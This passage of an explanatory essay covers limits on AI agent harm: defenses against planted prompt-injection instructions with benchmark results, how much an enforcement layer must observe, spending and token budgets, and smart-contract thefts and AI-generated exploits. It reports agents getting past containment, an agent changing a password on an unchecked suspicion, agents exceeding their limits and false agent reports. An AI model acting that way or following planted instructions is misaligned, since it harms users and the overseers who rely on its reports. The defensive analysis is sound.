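Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that these comparisons are unfair to the secure designs. An ordinary agent in real use often has to ask a person to approve each consequential action, and benchmark scores ignore those interruptions. They built a successor to FIDES called PRUDENTIA and counted how often each agent needed approval.

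PRUDENTIA gives the planning model the labels and policies that apply, so the model can look for a plan that breaks no rules. The model must also explain why it needs to read a hidden variable before opening it. The agent can ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which relabels the data as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

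These are the results with GPT-5:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

On its own, PRUDENTIA completed about as many tasks as an ordinary agent with a person approving every consequential action. With this model, most of the loss in completed tasks has disappeared. But the result depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed only 42.5% of tasks without approvals, fewer than the 50.3% for FIDES. The researchers roughly estimate that, with GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA also cost about 4 to 10 times as much per task as a simpler agent that only tracked labels.

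The AgentDojo results with approvals do not show whether people catch attacks, because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would reject any action that came from planted instructions. The researchers acknowledge that people who see frequent requests may start approving them without thinking. Endorsement makes this mistake more serious, because one careless click could authorize ten actions.

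A second benchmark, WASP, tested attacks on agents that use websites. Planted instructions diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. The user's tasks in WASP were to post a comment or upvote a post, so PRUDENTIA never had to read the untrusted text to decide what to do.

FIDES, CaMeL and PRUDENTIA all assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. Their guarantees don't cover a user who asks for something harmful or a tool whose description contains an attack. *PACE* (2026) is designed for deployments where attackers can write some of the descriptions the planner reads.

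*Bounded Agents* drops the assumption about the model and tests enforcement when agents delegate work to one another. Its experiment inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker had taken over the model completely. Whether the call goes through therefore depends mostly on the enforcement software and hardly at all on how well the model resists.

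### What the enforcement layer has to see

In *AI Harness*, Zhong and Zhu (2026) ask how much the enforcement layer, the software between a model and its tools, must observe before anyone can certify its choices. The model proposes an action. The layer receives the proposal and some readings, then carries out, changes, delays or refuses the action. A layer without memory does the same thing whenever the proposal and readings are the same, so it needs one action that is safe in every situation that could produce them.

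Suppose a chemical plant has four tanks and pressure is rising in one of them. An agent proposes to "release the pressure." Opening that tank's valve prevents an explosion, opening any other valve spills acid, and doing nothing lets the tank burst. Each action is safe in at most one of the four situations, so the layer's readings have to distinguish all four, which takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

For the general case, Zhong and Zhu draw a graph for each proposal. Each point is a situation in which the model might make that proposal, and a line joins two points if no single action is safe in both situations. The layer needs at least as many distinct readings as the smallest number of colors that can paint the points without a line joining two of the same color. For the tanks, that number is four.

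They also give a bound for unreliable sensors. Suppose q situations are equally likely and no two share a safe action. If the layer may choose an action without a safety guarantee with probability at most ε, its reading Y must carry at least this much information about the situation X:

I(X; Y) ≥ log₂ q − h(ε) − ε × log₂(q − 1)

Here h(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability ε. For four tanks and a 1% error rate, the minimum mutual information is 2 − 0.081 − 0.016, or about 1.90 bits. In weapons assistance, the designer wanted to keep mutual information below a limit, but an enforcement layer needs a minimum amount to work.

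Meeting the minimum does not guarantee safety. Suppose the safe actions in three situations are 1 or 2, 2 or 3, and 1 or 3. Every pair of situations shares a safe action, so the graph has no lines and the bound requires only one reading. Yet no single action is safe in all three, so a layer that can't tell them apart will sometimes choose an unsafe one. A layer can guarantee safety if and only if every group of situations it can't tell apart has a safe action in common. The bounds also assume that the layer has no memory. A layer that remembers earlier events can use them to make up for poor readings.

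In many systems refusing is always safe, so the layer can avoid the problem by refusing everything without observing anything, but then the agent gets no work done. Zhong and Zhu saw this in an experiment where a language model proposed updates to a simulated service. They excluded 22 runs, about 5% of the total, because the model's proposals fell outside the range the guarantee assumed. With full information and authority, the layer completed and verified all 428 remaining tasks. When they removed its readings of the service's condition, it broke no rules but completed no tasks. When they removed only its ability to check results, it completed 410 tasks but could not certify any of them.

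The same reasoning applies to the agent that reports, "The backup finished." A layer that checks only the sender, the recipient and the permission gets the same input whether or not the report is true. To send every true report and block every false one, it needs at least one more bit of information, which has to come from the disk.

### Misleading a client with permission

An agent with permission to email a client can deceive her without gaining any new permission, obeying an attacker or sending her data she isn't allowed to read. Whether the message is deceptive depends on how it relates to the facts, her beliefs, and the agent's beliefs and intentions, and the permission graph is the same either way.

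The tests of FIDES included related attacks, which change the wording of a message without changing the agent's actions or revealing secrets. Costa and colleagues don't count these. For example, an email could tell the isolated model to return an empty summary, and the agent would then send that summary to a colleague without violating any policy. They note that a stricter policy could require the text itself to be trusted, but the agent could then never send anyone a summary of outside mail.

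An agent can also misuse its rights when nobody is attacking it. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment, judged it suspicious without reading its description, and changed the password. The agent broke no rule, because the payment amount was trusted data.

Designers can respond by taking the right away. An agent with no way to contact clients can't deceive them, insult them or send them fake invoices. This works without a definition of deception, insult or fraud. In terms of the resource argument, the limit is zero, and the necessity premise is that harming clients in these ways requires a channel to them. Designers may be able to prove this premise inside a system they built themselves, because they know every channel. The premise also doesn't weaken as models improve. A payment from an account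 will always require access to the account, whereas the compute needed to train a capable model keeps falling.

This restriction also stops the agent from sending honest emails to clients. As a compromise, the agent could write drafts for an employee to send, but an employee who believed a false draft would send it. An auditor should therefore include people in the graph. Even without drafts, if an employee reads the agent's reports and talks to clients, there is a path from the agent to the clients.

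Removing permissions works best for harms that require an unusual permission. Most office assistants have no reason to order DNA or control a dam, so their developers lose little by blocking those actions. Blocking DNA orders would stop an agent from placing one itself, but not from explaining a procedure to a user who then places the order. Giving dangerous advice requires only permission to answer questions, which a chatbot needs to be useful.

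Finally, these proofs assume that the enforcement software works and that the graph matches the real system. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed incidents in which AI agents got past boundaries meant to contain them. A forgotten shared password can also give an agent access that the graph doesn't show. An auditor who relies on a missing arrow has to check that the real network doesn't allow that access either, and check again whenever someone changes the network.

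## Money and token budgets: conserved exactly, and still open to harm

Permission to pay suppliers does not set how much an agent may pay them. A company can give ten agents that permission at no cost, but if it gives one agent $10, it has $10 less for the others. Money is conserved here, like the blocks in Feynman's story, and an accountant can track it without knowing how an agent makes decisions.

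Developers usually pay for a model by the token. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes an engineering team that ran four research agents in late 2025. Two of the agents got stuck asking each other for clarification, and nobody noticed for eleven days, by which time the bill had reached $47,000.

### Dividing a budget

Ye and Tan propose a "conservation law" to prevent such bills. For each resource, such as tokens or dollars, the agents together may not use more than the system's budget, B. If agent 1 uses c₁, agent 2 uses c₂ and so on, then

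c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B.

The rule for delegation is meant to guarantee this. An agent that starts other agents has to give each of them a budget, and those budgets may not add up to more than its own:

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ ≤ R(parent).

Suppose the first agent has 100,000 tokens and gives 40,000 to a researcher agent. The researcher can start 20 helpers, but their budgets must come out of its 40,000. No agent can create budget, so the tokens used and the tokens left always add up to the 100,000 issued.

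The parent agent also uses tokens, so Ye and Tan hold back a reserve, typically 10–15% of the total. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) instead counts the parent's own use in the sum. It proves that if each agent stays within its budget, total use cannot exceed the first agent's budget. This holds however often the agents retry failed work, because retries draw on the same budget.

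Ye and Tan tested their law on 50 research topics. For each topic, one agent gathered material, a second analyzed it and a third wrote a report. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models and shared at most 100,000 tokens. In all 50 trials, the budgets handed out stayed within the total, as the allocation law requires.

In one trial, though, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. The monitor checks between actions, and a call's token count is known only after the call returns. For example, an agent that has used 30,000 tokens is within its limit, so the monitor allows another call. If that call uses 26,000 tokens, the total reaches 56,000 before the monitor can halt the agent.

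The experiment therefore confirmed the law for budgets but not for use. If three agents had budgets of 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 tokens and each overshot by 16,000, they would use 138,000 tokens, although their combined budgets were within the 100,000 limit. A stricter monitor could calculate the most tokens a call might use from its input length and a maximum output length, and refuse any call that might exceed the budget. It would sometimes refuse calls that would have stayed within budget.

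Budgets may also reduce how much useful work agents complete. On 70 programming problems, agents with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision used 90% fewer tokens than agents with no token limit and up to six rounds. The agents with a budget solved 52.9% of the problems and the others solved 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### A hundred dollars a day

A spending cap can be exact, because the price of a payment is normally known before the money moves. Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent its own account, and the bank refuses any payment that would take the day's total above $100. Define direct loss as money that leaves the account through the agent's payments. Over 30 days the direct loss is at most

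30 × $100 = $3,000.

The limit holds whether the agent is careless, dishonest or following instructions that an attacker planted in an email. Unlike a threshold for training compute, it doesn't need updating as models improve. The resource argument's necessity premise is true by definition here, since losing money from the account means that money leaves it.

Starting more agents doesn't raise the maximum direct loss if they all share the account's limit, because their losses add up toward that one limit. But if each of 50 sub-agents had its own limit of $100 a day, together they could spend $5,000 a day.

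Even a shared limit can fail when messages get lost. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget of two payments, one for worker A and one for worker B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller assumes that A has failed and returns A's share to the budget.
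4. B spends the returned share.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The workers have now made three payments on a budget that covers two. If each payment was $50, they have spent $150 from a $100 budget, although the allocation looked correct at every step.

Zhu and Wang keep A's share reserved until there is reliable evidence of what happened to the payment, and a long wait does not count as evidence. If nobody ever finds out, the share stays reserved permanently, so the company may lose the use of money it never spent. Their proof assumes that every payment passes through a gateway that checks the reservation first.

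The cap covers only payments, so an agent with access to email could still agree to a $50,000 order. No money would leave the account that day, but the company might owe $50,000. To limit such commitments, the company would have to count them against the budget when the agent makes them, or prevent the agent from making them.

### What $20 can buy

watchTowr's *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* describes a purchase that a $100 cap would have allowed. In 2024, researchers at the security company bought an expired internet domain. It had once hosted the official directory of who owns each web address ending in .mobi, and many computers were still consulting it. According to Domain Incite, a news site for the domain industry, the researchers' replacement server received 2.5 million queries from 135,000 systems in less than a week.

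Some of the queries came from certificate authorities, which issue the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. One of them, GlobalSign, would have accepted watchTowr's email address as the contact for microsoft.mobi. The researchers stopped there, and SC Media reports that no fraudulent certificate was issued. A criminal might have used the same purchase to impersonate any website with a .mobi address.

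The buyers were people, but an agent with a budget of $100 a day could have bought five such domains. A cap low enough to stop the purchase would also stop a florist's agent from spending $20 on a domain for her shop. The price did not reflect the damage a buyer could do, and that damage would have fallen on other people, whose money was not part of the buyer's budget.

Many harms don't require a purchase. An agent that lies to a client by email spends no money and uses only a few dozen tokens.

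### A theft that balances

A spending cap protects only the account's owner. A ledger that covers everybody's accounts would include the victims too, and smart contracts make it possible to test whether this closes the gap. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move digital money on a blockchain, which is a shared public ledger. A developer can write a rule into the program, and if a transaction breaks the rule, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction.

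One common rule is that all balances of a token, here a unit of digital money, must add up to its total supply. *Detecting Standard Violation Errors in Smart Contracts* (2018) says that every contract following ERC-20, a widely used token standard, should always satisfy this rule.

Take a token with a supply of 100 and three account holders:

| Event | Ann | Ben | Cal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
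| Start | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Cal steals 30 from Ben | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Ben pays Cal 30 for a bicycle | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Cal creates 30 new tokens for himself | 50 | 30 | 50 | 130 |

The rule blocks the last event, because the balances would add up to 130 when the supply is 100. It permits the theft, which subtracts 30 from one balance and adds 30 to another. The theft and the sale result in the same final balances, so nothing calculated from those balances can distinguish them.

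Counterfeiting of this kind happened in April 2018, when an arithmetic error in a token called BEC let an attacker send huge numbers of tokens he did not own. A check of the total supply could have caught it.

The supply rule didn't help in a more recent theft. KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH. To move rsETH off Ethereum, its main blockchain, a holder locks the tokens in an escrow contract and receives the same number of copies on another blockchain. When the holder returns the copies, the escrow releases the originals. The escrow relied on one outside verifier to confirm that the copies had been returned.

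On April 18, 2026, attackers caused the verifier to confirm a return that never happened, and the escrow sent them 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. OAK Research's *KelpDAO Hack* (2026) reports that the escrow's balance fell from 116,723 to 223, which is exactly the amount the attackers received. The tokens moved between accounts and the contract created no new ones, so the supply rule held on Ethereum throughout. The security firm OpenZeppelin found no flaw in the token's logic and wrote that the contracts "performed exactly as written."

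The theft did break the broader rule that the escrow must hold at least as many tokens as there are copies on other blockchains. By OAK Research's figures, the remaining tokens covered at most about a quarter of the claims. But the escrow contract had no direct access to the other blockchains and relied on the verifier for that information, and the attackers had compromised the verifier.

### AI agents and contract flaws

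In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, reported how well AI agents could exploit flawed contracts. They ran the attacks on simulated copies of blockchains, so nobody lost money. They tested ten models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models produced working exploits for 207 of them, worth $550.1 million in simulated funds. Some of these attacks may have appeared in the models' training data. On contracts attacked after the training data ended, three of the models produced exploits worth up to $4.6 million.

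The researchers also ran two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both found two new flaws, with exploits worth $3,694. One flaw let anyone withdraw fees meant for somebody else. Such a withdrawal is a transfer, like Cal's theft, so a supply check would have missed it. Four days after the models found the flaw, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

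These results also show why a token budget is a poor limit on other people's losses. GPT-5's runs cost $3,476 in total, or about $1.22 per contract, so a budget of $100 a day would pay for runs on about 80 contracts. An exploit's value depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and the researchers found no meaningful link to the exploit's complexity. A fixed budget also buys more as models improve. The researchers estimate that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successful exploits from the same compute budget as six months earlier.

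AI developers have released stronger models since then. Researchers have also built another benchmark, EVMBench, with 120 flaws from 40 codebases. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators concluded agents had more trouble discovering flaws than repairing or exploiting them. The same abilities could help programmers find flaws in their code before releasing it.

### Rules about who may lose what

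A more detailed rule might forbid any drop in a person's balance without that person's approval. This separates Cal's theft from Ben's purchase if the ledger records approvals as well as balances. Blockchains already require the owner's digital signature for an ordinary payment. The rule doesn't help if somebody tricks the owner into signing. It is also harder to state for a contract that holds many people's money, because the contract has to determine who is entitled to what.

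*Automated Attack Synthesis for Constant Product Market Makers* (2024) gives a rule for one such case, a program that exchanges one token for another. Users should not be able to get tokens from it for free. In January 2023, an attacker broke this rule and stole about $225,000 by exploiting a contract that mistakenly paid out a token's built-in tax twice.

Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, wrote a rule of this kind for each of 28 real attacks. When they replayed the attacks against the protected contracts, the rules stopped all 28. Only six of the rules were in the family covering ledgers, supply and conservation. The others limited things such as prices or who could call a function.

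Two researchers, working independently, each spent up to eight hours per case writing the rules, and they already knew how the attack had happened. They failed to produce a rule for another 25 attacks, which they attribute to limited time and limited knowledge of the contracts. Three automated tools together found only two of the 28 rules.

Some rules also blocked honest users. Bobadilla and colleagues replayed 108,637 past transactions, and 98.3% had the same outcome. Of the 1,526 that changed, 870 came from two contracts whose rules were too narrow. A rule that let only a contract's governors call a certain function stopped an attack, but it would also have blocked 88 of 93 past calls. Those 88 came from a program that did routine maintenance.

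The rules also blocked rescues. In one case, a well-meaning hacker used a flaw to withdraw money before a second thief could take it. Bobadilla and colleagues call such rescues "technically equivalent to an exploit," and they needed outside labels to tell rescues from thefts. So whether a withdrawal is a theft can depend on what the person intends to do with the money, even when every step is on a public ledger.

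Developers can't simply copy rules from one contract to another. *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (2024) examined 2,181 rules from 63 security audits and found that 62% fitted none of its general templates, mostly because they applied to only one service.

Every function that moves money also has to enforce the rule. Euler Finance, a lending service, checked in every such function that borrowers could cover their debts, until an upgrade added one without the check. Stephens, who runs the auditing firm Veridise, writes that this led to the theft of about $197 million in March 2023, although auditors had reviewed the upgrade.

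A complete rule for KelpDAO would have needed to cover the outside verifier. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) recommends listing every party a system trusts and working out what happens if an attacker takes over any of them. The company sells this kind of analysis, but the KelpDAO theft supports its recommendation. According to OpenZeppelin, requiring a second, independent verifier would have blocked this attack. Attackers who compromised both verifiers could still have succeeded.

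A spending cap would have limited the loss without any rule about who deserved the money. Suppose the escrow could release at most 5,000 rsETH in any hour. KelpDAO paused its contracts about 46 minutes after the theft began, so the thieves could have taken no more than that amount, or about $12.5 million at the same price. If nobody had noticed for a day, the cap would have allowed them to take everything. The cap would also have delayed honest holders. Moving 20,000 rsETH would have taken at least three hours.
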